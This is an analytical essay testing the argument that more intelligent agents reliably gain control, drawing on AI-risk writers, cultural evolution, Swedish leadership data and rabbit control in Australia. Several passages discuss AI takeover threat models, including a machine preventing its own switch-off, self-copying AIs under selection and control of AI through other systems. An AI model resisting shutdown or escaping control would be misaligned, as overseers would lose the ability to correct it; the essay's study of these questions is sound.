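# Does greater intelligence reliably give control over other agents?

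## The claim that the more intelligent party ends up in control

Much of the writing on the risks of advanced AI relies on a comparison between species. Humans decide what happens to gorillas, chimpanzees and tigers, although these animals are stronger, and the usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. If people build machines far more intelligent than themselves, they may end up in the gorillas' position. In a hopeful version of this idea, the builders expect to keep the power for themselves. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) attributes the race toward superhuman AI to the belief that "intelligence = power", with each competitor betting that it will be the best holder of that power.

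The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans control the fate of other species.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent than those species.
3. An AI more intelligent than people would therefore control people.

Premise 2 explains one outcome, the dominance of a single species. But the conclusion depends on a general rule, usually unstated, that the more intelligent party gains control, whoever the parties are.

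### From Turing to Carlsmith

The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) gave an early version of the claim, one that did not appeal to human control over apes, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. Turing argued that thinking machines would not die and could converse with each other to sharpen their wits, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". A machine could have long life and easy communication without being any cleverer than a person.

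Turing also considered the obvious remedy of turning off the power at strategic moments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the passage in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). Russell thinks the remedy would fail because a superintelligent machine would already have thought of it and taken steps to prevent it. But foreseeing a threat is different from being able to stop it. A chess player can see checkmate coming and have no move that prevents it, and a machine that expects to be switched off still needs some way to keep people away from the switch.

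The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans could depend in the same way on a machine. Stuart Russell called this worry the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). A review in The Next Web described the problem as whether humans can maintain "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Russell wrote that chimpanzees and other species "survive only because we deign to allow it".

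The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls the same reasoning the "second species" argument. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), on artificial general intelligence, Ngo starts from the fact that intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. Ngo argues that AIs will eventually surpass people at the tasks by which people keep control, and that if the AIs do not want to obey, humanity will drop to second place. Ngo divides the argument into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; the AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; those goals will conflict with human ones; and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. Only the fourth claim is about who ends up in control, and it is the one that experience with rabbits or bacteria can help assess. Ngo admits that the short version of the argument relies on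 vague concepts, and defends the weaker claim that there is a significant chance of this outcome unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

Other statements range from cautious to sweeping. A line quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) holds that if humans cede their position as the smartest on the planet, they "might also cede control", a claim weak enough for one precedent to support. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) goes much further, claiming that humans could do little against a highly intelligent AI that pursued selfish goals. It cites a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Even if Hinton is right about the record, it does not follow that more intelligent things control less intelligent ones, because very often neither side controls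 the other. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) gives the example of elephants, which do not rule gnats and have no obvious lead over them in control of the environment.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) for the foundation Open Philanthropy, makes the argument with chimpanzees instead of gorillas. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, and some people attribute this to intelligence rather than physical strength, so chimpanzees would have been wise to hesitate before building humans. Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and that human control over other species still has limits. He adds that intelligence may not be the best explanation of the control humans do have, even counting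 the culture and technology that build up around it.

Carlsmith gives more weight to another difference. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will shape many aspects of how they build and train AI. Carlsmith adds that whether this influence will be enough is a separate question. Comparisons with wild animals are little help in answering it, because nobody designed those animals.

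Carlsmith still did not dismiss the danger. The report put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a note added in 2022 raised the figure to more than 10 percent. On this view, the comparison between species supports caution. Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, reduces the comparison to a premise, that such AIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and a conclusion, "That's scary." A reader can accept that and still doubt that the more intelligent side generally wins.

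### Cognitive superiority, control and reliability

Grace complains that "control" is vague in these arguments, and "intelligence" is hardly more precise. A more exact term is "cognitive superiority", which means a clear advantage in learning, predicting, planning and inventing, held by an individual or an organised group. Ngo's definition in *AGI safety from first principles* is similar: the intelligent party is the one better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world. The definition of cognitive superiority includes groups because, as Carlsmith notes, the most powerful human actors have been groups with technology, not unaided individuals.

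Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, but have gained no security from it. Carlsmith replies that houses also differ in many dimensions, yet a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. Both replies work when the gap in intelligence is wide, but they help less when each party is better at different things, which fairly describes people and many AI systems.

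Control is the ability to bring another party to a chosen state and keep it there despite its resistance or growth. It takes four forms: eradication removes a population, suppression holds its numbers down, containment confines it to a place, and direction steers what it does. These have no fixed order of difficulty. A shepherd can direct a flock with a dog and a whistle, and could clear a cellar of rats without being able to direct them. Humans can kill gorillas, reduce their numbers or fence them in, but mostly don't direct what they do in the wild. AI developers want direction most, so human power over gorillas is a poor model of success for them.

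The definition includes growth because a population can defeat a controller without planning anything. Carlsmith makes a related distinction between nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread, and a power-seeking AI, which would be. Animals and microbes fall somewhere between the two, because they multiply, flee and adapt but have no strategy for defeating the people who pursue them.

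An agent can have the power to harm a population without controlling it. Suppose a farmer can kill any mouse within reach, and the hundred mice in the barn triple in number each season if nobody interferes. If the farmer kills fifty, the other fifty become 150 by the end of the season, which is more than there were at the start. A real example is the Emu War of 1932, when Australian soldiers used machine guns against emus but failed to rid the farms of them.

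Finally, "reliably" means usually succeeding against varied opponents, not just in one famous case. This matters because the argument about AI is a prediction about a new opponent.

### A sample with one winner

Taken alone, the example of humans and apes falls well short of showing that greater intelligence reliably gives control. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of success from past trials. If we assume beforehand that every success rate from zero to one is equally likely, then after *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One success in one trial gives two in three, while ten in ten would give eleven in twelve. Even two in three is too high here, since people picked the example because they already knew its outcome.

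Humans have prevailed over a great many species, but adding more examples does little to show which human advantage was decisive, because the winner is the same each time. Humans have hands, language and cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique built up over generations, as well as large brains. The usual examples of losing species also resemble one another. Gorillas, chimpanzees and tigers are all big animals that live in modest numbers and breed slowly.

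A better test would look at pairs of species that don't include humans. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, tries this. Chimpanzees do not reshape their surroundings to suit themselves, and the lions and leopards they live alongside fairly often kill them. If the smarter animal generally won, chimpanzees would have somewhat the same power over leopards that humans have over chimpanzees. The post finds no general pattern of smarter animals being safe from less smart ones or wiping them out, or of the smartest animal in an area controlling the local ecosystem. It is a set of self-described "underinformed musings", not a survey of the ecological literature. Still, Grace and Carlsmith give similar counterexamples, and a rule that fails for chimpanzees and leopards, chimpanzees and mice, and elephants and gnats does not hold for intelligence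 in general.

A defender of the argument can reply that intelligence may bring little control until a species crosses some threshold, and a great deal afterwards. The LessWrong post favours this reading, with a qualitative divide between humans and all other animals. Commenters suggested that the threshold might be passing knowledge down the generations, making weapons better than claws, or storing food. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument, because humans have already crossed that threshold. To conclude that AI would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, one needs a second, higher threshold, and nobody has observed one. The post treats its existence as an open question and finds no good reason for, say, 90 percent confidence.

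Chess and Go encourage the opposite intuition because the stronger mind wins those games almost every time. One commenter under the LessWrong post objected that most real conflicts are repeated and are not zero-sum, so both sides can lose at once. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each chooses whether to swerve. A driver who has visibly committed to going straight beats a rational opponent, whose best response is to swerve, and going straight takes very little intelligence. The example shows that the cleverer side can lose, but not how often this happens.

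Grace also finds a gap in the theory. Suppose Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David starts with more money, allies and standing. The argument assumes that Charlotte's share of control will grow until it exceeds David's. Grace knows of no reason to expect intelligence in particular to outweigh every other starting advantage. It might do so given enough time, but the less intelligent side may multiply in that time.

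### Growth, generations and selection

What an opponent can do with that time depends partly on its growth factor and generation time. The growth factor, written λ, is the number by which a population multiplies in a given period when nothing removes its members. For the mice in the barn it was 3 per season. Generation time is the average interval between the births of parents and their offspring. A female gorilla has her first infant at about ten and usually bears one at a time, about four or more years apart, while some bacteria divide every twenty minutes in good conditions. If a controller needs a year to organise a campaign, it will face largely the same gorillas at the end of that year, but bacteria could have gone through thousands of generations.

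Selection occurs when members of a population differ, pass on some of their differences, and survive or breed at different rates because of them. If a poison kills nine mice in ten and the survivors lived because of an inherited trait, such as a tougher liver or a distaste for bait, more of the next generation will have that trait, and the same dose will kill fewer of them. Incomplete control can therefore make the variants it fails to stop more common. This process, called selection for escape, requires no intelligence in the mice.

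Software can have a short generation time too. Another commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that training a human expert takes twenty to thirty years, while an AI could copy itself in seconds to minutes, and if the copies differed in heritable ways, selection could act on them.

Pests and diseases are a useful test of the general rule because humans are always far more intelligent than they are. People eradicated smallpox but failed to eradicate rabbits in Australia. The intelligence gap was enormous in both cases, so the explanation for the different outcomes has to lie in the opponent, in the tools people had at the time, or in how much they were willing to spend and how well they agreed. Rabbits show the effect of fast reproduction, and bacteria show the effect of adaptation. Emus and rats show the difficulty of dealing with dispersal and with the last few survivors. These factors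 can never be separated perfectly, since a species that breeds fast is usually numerous as well. The successes against smallpox, the cattle disease rinderpest and rats on islands therefore matter as much as the failures.

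## Whether intelligence explains human dominance

The second premise of the argument is that humans control other species because humans are more intelligent. Testing this premise requires an account of how intelligence leads to control. The usual explanation is that more intelligent creatures form more accurate expectations of what causes what, and so make better tools. Tools and planning allow them to coordinate in larger groups, which gather more resources, and with enough resources these groups control their rivals.

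### The links between intelligence and control

Individual intelligence explains most of the first link. An intelligent tracker can tell from a footprint that an animal is lame, which a duller tracker would miss. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich doubt that intelligence explains human success, but in *The cultural niche* (2011) they still think it likely that the average human is better than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and working out what others have in mind.

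Making tools takes more than understanding how they work. The maker needs materials, time for failed attempts, and usually an earlier tool to improve on. The simplest way to get a powerful bow is to make a long one from a dense, springy wood such as yew. The Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic had only driftwood, horn and antler, so they made short bows that curved forward when unstrung, and lashed a web of sinew along the back to take the strain. An inventor starting from nothing would have had to find all of these features, while a hunter who already had a fair bow could change one of them and see whether the arrows flew further.

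Coordination in groups depends on communication, trust and rules about who does what. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, describes an experiment in which groups solved puzzles, negotiated and played checkers. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, but this had more to do with how well the members coordinated than with their average intelligence or that of the smartest member. Ants have very small brains, yet they cooperate in enormous colonies.

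A party's resources depend heavily on where it starts. The central Inuit had intricate equipment but lived in small groups, on land and ice that yielded little food. How much control resources bring also depends on the opponent's growth factor. Control can even arise without intelligence, since some parasites that have no brain steer the behaviour of their hosts.

The links can also reinforce one another. A group with spare food can support people who study or invent full-time, and their discoveries may bring in more food. A small advantage in intelligence could therefore grow into a large advantage in power, as long as each generation keeps what the last one learned.

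### Knowledge that accumulates over generations

The writer David Chapman objects in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. In the passage, which a commenter quotes under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, Chapman argues that technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than a rise in innate intelligence. Chapman thinks the same is almost certainly true of the increase in power since the industrial revolution. Another commenter estimates that *Homo sapiens* appeared about 200,000 years ago, farming 12,000 years ago, the first known city 9,000 years ago and writing perhaps 5,000 years ago. On those figures, people have farmed for the last 6 percent of their history.

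Boyd, Richerson and Henrich lend Chapman some support in *The cultural evolution of technology*, writing that until recently human artifacts were not obviously more complex than those of organisms with limited cognitive capacities and no cultural learning. But Chapman's figure of a few thousand years is too short. People had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, which only one other land mammal, a rodent, had managed, and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. Chapman's main point still holds, because human power has grown enormously since farming began without any comparable change in the human brain.

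The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that people owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, and Boyd, Richerson and Henrich defend the same view in *The cultural niche*. They argue that the most important techniques are beyond what any individual could discover in a lifetime. They contrast this with the "cognitive niche" view of the psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who hold that humans have an unusual ability to reason about cause and effect and so to improvise solutions to new problems. On that view, clever individuals make the discoveries, and learning from others mostly lets many people benefit from their effort.

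Some evidence comes from explorers who died where local people lived well. Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out from Britain in 1845 with two ships, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short the men tried to escape on foot, and all 129 died, mainly from starvation and scurvy, as Boyd recounts in *Culture*. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for centuries, and the name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The British had the same innate intelligence as the Netsilik and about two years to work out how to survive there.

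They lacked knowledge such as how to hunt seals through the ice. An Inuit hunter opened a seal's breathing hole, smelled it to make sure a seal still used it, and felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler. The hunter then covered most of the hole with snow, tethered a bit of down over the gap and stood motionless, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik and learned from them how to hunt seals, make skin clothing and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived.

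Some of the difference between Franklin's and Amundsen's outcomes may be due to group size and luck. Franklin's party was very large for a place where the Inuit lived in small groups, while Amundsen had a crew of six to feed. Lead from tinned food may also have weakened Franklin's men.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland provide a better comparison, because their knowledge changed while the people and the place stayed the same. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. When explorers wintered there in 1853 and 1861, the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used to catch fish. They could not hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful local char. They remembered the missing tools but could not recreate them. In about 1862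 Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools, which the Polar Inuit took up at once, and their falling population began to rise. They could have lost and regained the tools without any change in their intelligence. Tasmanians also gradually lost some of their more complex tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia.

Culture can also preserve techniques that nobody understands. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by long leaching and toasting. Small amounts of cyanide cause serious harm over years but are too small to taste. A clever cook who shortened the process and judged the result by flavour would therefore slowly poison the household. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* uses this example from Henrich to show that some useful practices have to survive in spite of individual intelligence.

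Copying alone does not make a population better adapted, however. Suppose a useful technique is worth 10 units of food and working it out takes effort worth 3, so each learner nets 7. Imitators avoid that effort and at first gain the full 10, so imitation spreads. But conditions change, and as more people copy other copiers, more of what they copy is out of date. Imitation stops spreading when only 70 percent of copied techniques still work, because imitators then average 7 too, and the population does no better than it did before anyone imitated. Boyd and colleagues use models of this kind to argue against the cognitive view, which rests on the assumption that easy copying helps the population. Copying raises the average only if it also helps the population produce useful knowledge, for example because people copy the most successful hunters or improve a design a little before passing it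 on.

Some improvements can happen by accident. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer tried to steady a kayak for shooting by fixing a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a ship's rudder. It did not work very well, but younger hunters copied it. Their rudders were crude, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates kept a kayak on course while its owner aimed a gun, and over fifty years, small changes turned them into the modern keel.

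### The reply that culture itself depends on intelligence

A defender of the second premise can accept all this and point out that chimpanzees have no kayaks. If cumulative culture gave humans their power, and only an intelligent species can have cumulative culture, intelligence still explains human dominance indirectly. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, a modelling study, offers some support. In its simulations, agents with too little capacity to represent their surroundings never came to rely on social learning, because their neighbours behaved too unreliably to be worth copying. The paper compares this result with earlier findings that cumulative culture emerges only above certain thresholds of individual problem-solving ability.

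Experiments with puzzle boxes suggest that the relevant ability is copying others faithfully, even when the purpose of a step is unclear. When an adult opens a box using some necessary steps and some useless ones, children copy all of them, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones. The chimpanzees' method is more efficient for the box, but a species that skipped every step it saw no purpose in would have trouble preparing bitter manioc, which is toxic unless it is processed in several steps whose purpose is not obvious.

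Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, propose that accurate copying, teaching and innovation evolved among foragers who lived with unrelated people and moved often between camps. An equally intelligent species that lived in closed family groups might have accumulated much less culture. Intelligence therefore looks like one necessary condition among several. The second premise is true if it means that humans could not have gained their position without intelligence, but the argument about AI needs the stronger claim that intelligence was enough.

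An AI trained on human records does not start where the first humans did, so the cultural account is less reassuring than it would be if a new machine had to build up its own culture. One commenter on the LessWrong thread says that language models benefit from the "culture overhang" of the internet, a huge stock of accumulated knowledge that they can absorb all at once. The commenter doubts that anyone with the necessary computers and code in 1950 could have got much out of such a model, because there was no internet to train it on.

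An AI that starts with human culture has what people already have, so to gain an advantage it would have to use that culture better or add to it faster. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the difference in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans is a step from zero to one, which cannot happen again. A commenter on LessWrong makes a similar argument and concludes that the only remaining difference would be speed.

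Speed could matter a great deal, though. Another commenter imagines being awake only one day each month while everyone else lives as normal, and expects to be overwhelmed after a few waking days. That person would be about thirty times slower than everyone else, but no less intelligent. Vinding's argument shows that the step from chimpanzees to humans is a poor guide to the size of the next difference, but not that the next difference will be small.

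Records also leave out some of what people know. Franklin's officers had a library but did not know how to catch seals, and the Polar Inuit remembered kayaks but could not build one. An AI that knows only what people have written down may lack skills that people pass on by showing each other. How much this would limit it depends on the task and on whether it can watch people or run its own trials.

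### Intelligence and power among people

Researchers can test the premise more directly among humans, because they can measure both people's intelligence and the positions they reach. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a systematic review, draws on four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. They found a correlation of around 0.20 between intelligence and leadership. Squaring that figure shows that differences in intelligence statistically account for about 4 percent of the variation in leadership.

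Genetic data give a similar result. A genetic correlation measures how much the genetic influences on two traits overlap. *Genetics, leadership position, and well-being* reports that holding a leadership position has a genetic correlation of 0.20 with intelligence and 0.40 with risk tolerance.

Sweden has unusually good records because its army tested nearly every young man at about eighteen, before a career could affect the scores. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, of whom 26,000 became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company, defined as one with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about 1.3 billion dollars), had a higher cognitive score than 83 percent of the male population. About 220,000 of the men scored at least as high as that chief executive.

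The executives stood out more in what the army called noncognitive ability, a psychologist's rating of qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. The median large-company executive scored higher than 92 percent of men on that measure and was taller than 74 percent.

Figures from Adams and colleagues imply that their sample included roughly 150 large-company executives. Fewer than one in five of these executives came from the top 5 percent of men in cognitive ability. If cognitive ability alone had decided who got those jobs, all of them would have come from about the top 0.01 percent. Some able men no doubt preferred medicine or research, but preference is not the whole explanation, because about 18,000 men already working in management had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company executive. The traits also explained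 only about a tenth of the pay gap between these executives and the general population.

Swedish politicians also score above average on cognitive tests. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the army's test results to election records covering about 50,000 elected politicians, although cognitive scores were available only for men born from 1951 to 1980. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the population average, or about 10 points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. Members of parliament scored 0.84 above, or about 13 points. An average mayor would score higher than about three quarters of men, and an average member of parliament higher than about four fifths.

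Family privilege explains only part of politicians' higher cognitive scores, since politicians outscored their own siblings by 70 percent as much as they outscored the population. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, by Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, also found that Finnish candidates scored above the population on the army's tests, and that elected politicians scored higher still.

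But the cleverest groups were not the most powerful. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores of the occupations that Dal Bó and colleagues compared, followed by academic economists and political scientists, who had among the lowest scores for leadership. In Sweden, then, higher intelligence makes a powerful position more likely, but a moderate advantage in intelligence often matters less than temperament, ambition or luck.

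These results are much weaker evidence about large gaps in intelligence, because the people in the studies are all fairly similar. A cause can look weak in a sample where it hardly varies, a problem statisticians call range restriction. Some leadership studies make it worse by including only people who are already managers. The Swedish studies mostly avoid this because they cover nearly all men, but they still cover only humans.

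A standard formula shows how much this could matter. Let *r* be the correlation in the narrow group, and let *u* be the number of times wider the spread of intelligence is in a broader group. If each extra point of intelligence has the same effect in both groups, and other causes vary by the same amount, the correlation in the broader group is

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If the correlation among people is *r* = 0.20, it rises to 0.52 in a group with three times the spread of intelligence, and to 0.90 in a group with ten times the spread. A cause that explains 4 percent of the variation among people could therefore explain about 80 percent in a group that also included much more and much less intelligent agents.

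The calculation assumes that extra intelligence always brings more control. Adams and colleagues found that executives' pay rose almost linearly with their traits, but only within the human range. Beyond some point, the benefit can level off. In noughts and crosses, an adult beats a small child, but a genius can only draw with an adult who knows the game. Weak correlations among people are therefore no evidence that a much more intelligent AI would be weak. The calculation can't show that it would be powerful either, because that depends on whether extra intelligence keeps helping in struggles for control, as it does in chess, or levels off, as it does in noughts and crosses.

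These studies also differ from the argument about AI because the people in them gained power by consent. A Swedish mayor takes office because a party and its voters agree to it, and a chief executive because a board does. Neither has to defeat an opponent who refuses to recognise the result.

### Less intelligent parties that control more intelligent ones

Geoffrey Hinton makes the general claim that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He allows one exception, a baby controlling its mother, which he credits to evolution. The baby's control is limited. Without any plan, it can get her out of bed at night to feed it, because she cares about it and finds its crying hard to bear, but it cannot choose her job or her friends. Its power depends on her motives, which evolution had a very long time to shape. AI developers who hope to direct a more intelligent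 system through its motives have to create those motives themselves, and much more quickly.

Other exceptions are easy to find when the gap in intelligence is small. The Swedish executives of large companies had slightly lower cognitive scores, on average, than engineers. Some must have managed engineers more intelligent than themselves, with the help of contracts, salaries and company law.

A more ambitious answer to Hinton is that people already control things far more capable than any individual. *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* (Bowkis, 2025) gives the examples of nation states and large corporations, which combine many people's knowledge and skills and can do enormous damage, but still act mostly to humanity's benefit. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl likewise says superintelligence is "already all around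 us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures.

Groups often think better than their members. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment in which people tackled reasoning problems alone or in fours. The groups solved the solvable problems much more often, largely because members caught each other's mistakes. Averaging people's guesses of an object's weight also gives a better estimate than individuals do. But larger groups don't always do better. In an experiment with games of twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who voted over the internet on each move.

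A commenter on the AI Impacts article denies that corporations are superintelligences. The commenter argues that a strong chess program makes no mistakes an ordinary player could recognise, whereas corporations make obvious mistakes and sometimes persist in them for years. A company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive, because outsiders had seen the problem long before. This is a good objection to treating a corporation as a model of the most capable AI imaginable. It is a weaker objection to Bowkis's reply to Hinton, because a corporation can be foolish in some ways and still be far more capable than the people who regulate it.

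Bowkis concedes that a few individuals can control a powerful organisation only by influencing another entity of similar power, as when the European Union legislates against social media companies or one state imposes sanctions on another. Even this does not always succeed. This evidence suggests that people might control a very capable AI with the help of other very capable systems, provided that they could control those systems.

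People also govern organisations from the inside, which makes the comparison with AI weaker. Every organisation consists of people, who can refuse an order, resign, or tell a journalist what is going on. A president who wants soldiers to fire on a crowd needs soldiers willing to do it. An AI that carries out its own plans may not need anybody's cooperation in the same way. AI Impacts also notes that physical barriers such as fences can stop humans from spreading, but are less likely to stop software.

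## Rabbits in Australia and the rate of removal

Controlling rabbits in Australia involves few of the complications of power among people. Humans are clearly more intelligent than rabbits and did not need their consent. People have fought rabbits there for about 150 years with guns, poison, fences and viruses. They have greatly reduced the damage, but there are still rabbits across most of the continent.

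### The release and the spread

Rabbits reached Australia long before they became a pest. The First Fleet, which founded the British colony at Sydney, brought five domestic rabbits in 1788, and settlers brought more over the next seventy years. Most of these populations died out or stayed local. On Christmas Day 1859, a ship reached Melbourne with 24 rabbits for Thomas Austin, a settler who wanted game to hunt at the Barwon Park estate near Geelong. Some were wild rabbits from around the Austin family's property in England. In 1865 Austin told the local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 rabbits on the estate.

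Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, compared the DNA of rabbits from Australia, New Zealand, Britain and France. Of the 62 they sampled on the Australian mainland, 57 belonged to one closely related group, which they trace to Austin's shipment. They think this group's wild ancestry made it better suited to life in the open than the earlier arrivals, some of which were tame and had floppy ears. Graziers also helped by opening up pasture and killing predators. But rabbits also lived in New Zealand and Tasmania for decades before becoming a pest there, which is hard to explain by changes to the land alone. Rabbits had been mostly harmless in Australia for seventy years, so Austin's neighbours had little reason to worry when he brought in 24 more.

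According to the Commonwealth of Australia's *Background document* (2016), written for the national plan against rabbit damage, rabbits took about 15 years to reach the New South Wales border. They then spread faster, at up to 100 kilometres a year in dry country, and reached the west coast by 1906. They occupied two thirds of the continent within 70 years, faster than any other colonising mammal on record. People helped by carrying rabbits to new districts for meat and sport.

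### The removal threshold

Austin released at least 13 of the 24 rabbits, and within six years there were more than 14,000. To grow that much, the population had to multiply by about 3.2 each year if it started from 13 rabbits, or about 2.9 if it started from all 24. The growth factor, λ, was around 3, and probably higher, because Austin was shooting rabbits the whole time.

A simple calculation shows how many rabbits people would have had to kill. Suppose a population starts the year with *N* animals. Left alone, it has λ*N* at the end. If people remove a share *p* of those, (1 − *p*)λ*N* remain. The population holds level if that equals *N*, which means

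(1 − *p*)λ = 1, so *p* = 1 − 1/λ.

This share is the removal threshold. When λ is 3, the threshold is two thirds, because 100 rabbits become 300 and 200 of them must be removed. The farmer who killed half the mice in the barn each season was below the threshold, so the mice kept increasing.

When λ is 8, the threshold is seven eighths. Rabbits could reach a λ of 8 in very good conditions, since a female can bear five litters a year with up to seven young in each. If a pair had 35 young, and 14 of them survived the year along with both parents, two rabbits would have become 16.

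The threshold is far lower for gorillas than for rabbits. Gorillas start breeding so late and have infants so far apart that even if none died, the population would grow by only about 7 percent a year, and killing about 7 percent a year would stop that growth. Because some gorillas die of other causes, the true threshold is lower. Hunters can exceed it without a plan or even an intention to reduce the population. Humans therefore needed a much smaller advantage to endanger gorillas than to control rabbit numbers.

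Small differences around the threshold have large effects over time. With λ at 3, if people removed 60 percent of the rabbits every year, the population would still grow by 20 percent a year. If they removed 80 percent, it would shrink by 40 percent a year, and 100 million rabbits would fall to one in about 36 years. If people instead killed 99 percent of the rabbits once and then stopped, the population would triple each year and return to its old size in a little over four years.

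### Why the last rabbits take the most effort

These calculations treat λ as fixed, but no population can triple every year for long. The Commonwealth of Australia reports that only 1 to 10 percent of young rabbits survive their first year and 40 to 60 percent of adults survive each year. For females that bear 35 young, those rates give a λ between about 0.6 and 2.4, so the population shrinks even without removal in a bad year and more than doubles in a good one.

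Part of the difference comes from crowding. Births and deaths change with the number of animals in a place, which biologists call density dependence. After a cull, the survivors have more food, so they breed faster and lose fewer young. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) describes this effect in rabbits that survived the first great virus outbreaks. But at Lake Urana in New South Wales in the late 1960s, when rabbits were numerous again, a fifth of the sub-adults caught the virus and recovered but died soon afterwards, apparently of hunger. Shooting those rabbits would have made almost no difference to the size of the population.

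Density dependence makes each further reduction harder than the last. Suppose a valley has enough grass for 1,000 rabbits. At that number λ, the factor by which the population multiplies each season, is 1. It rises in a straight line towards 3 as the valley empties, so λ = 3 − 2*N*/1,000. At 500 rabbits, the population doubles over the season, and people have to kill 500 to bring it back down. At 100 rabbits, it grows to 280, and they have to kill 180. They kill fewer rabbits at the lower population, but a larger share of those present, 64 percent instead of 50.

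The remaining rabbits are also harder to find. If a night's shooting kills 1 percent of the rabbits still in the valley, holding the population at 500 takes 69 nights a year, and holding it at 100 takes 102. The shooters kill about seven rabbits a night when holding the population at 500 and fewer than two when holding it at 100. At ten, they would need more than five nights to kill each rabbit. A district that can pay for only 69 nights a year will keep its 500 rabbits indefinitely, however well it understands the problem.

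### Guns, warrens and fences

In 1887 the government of New South Wales offered £25,000 for an effective new way to exterminate rabbits. It received 1,456 suggestions, none of them both safe and effective. The French microbiologist Louis Pasteur proposed chicken cholera, a bacterial disease. In trials on an island in Sydney Harbour, rabbits that ate contaminated food died, but there was no evidence that they infected healthy ones. Without contagion, people would have had to lay the bacterium by hand, like any other poison.

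Landholders therefore had to rely on physical and chemical methods for decades. *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release*, a study of a virus used together with poison, lists shooting, trapping, poison baits, fumigation and the destruction of warrens, the burrows where rabbits shelter and breed. Shooting and poisoning kill rabbits but leave the survivors with more food. Destroying a warren has a more lasting effect because it exposes rabbits to predators and bad weather, which lowers λ itself. If λ fell from 3 to 1.5, the removal threshold would fall from two thirds to one third.

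Ripping a warren usually means dragging steel tines through it behind a tractor or bulldozer. This costs about A$10 to A$20 per warren, according to PestSmart's *Economic and environmental impacts of rabbits in Australia*. A farmer can often recover the cost through extra livestock or crops. Ripping warrens across a continent is harder, especially because some people made a living from trapping rabbits. Rabbits can also reinvade a cleared farm from any neighbouring farm that has not been cleared.

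Between 1901 and 1907, Western Australia built a fence from Cape Keraudren on its north-west coast to the Esperance area in the south to keep out rabbits spreading from the east. It failed. Rabbits can dig under a fence, and people leave gates open. *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* also lists large-scale rabbit-proof fences among the failed attempts at control. Even a brief gap was serious because there was so much empty pasture on the other side. Ten rabbits, tripling in number each year, would become 2,430 in five years.

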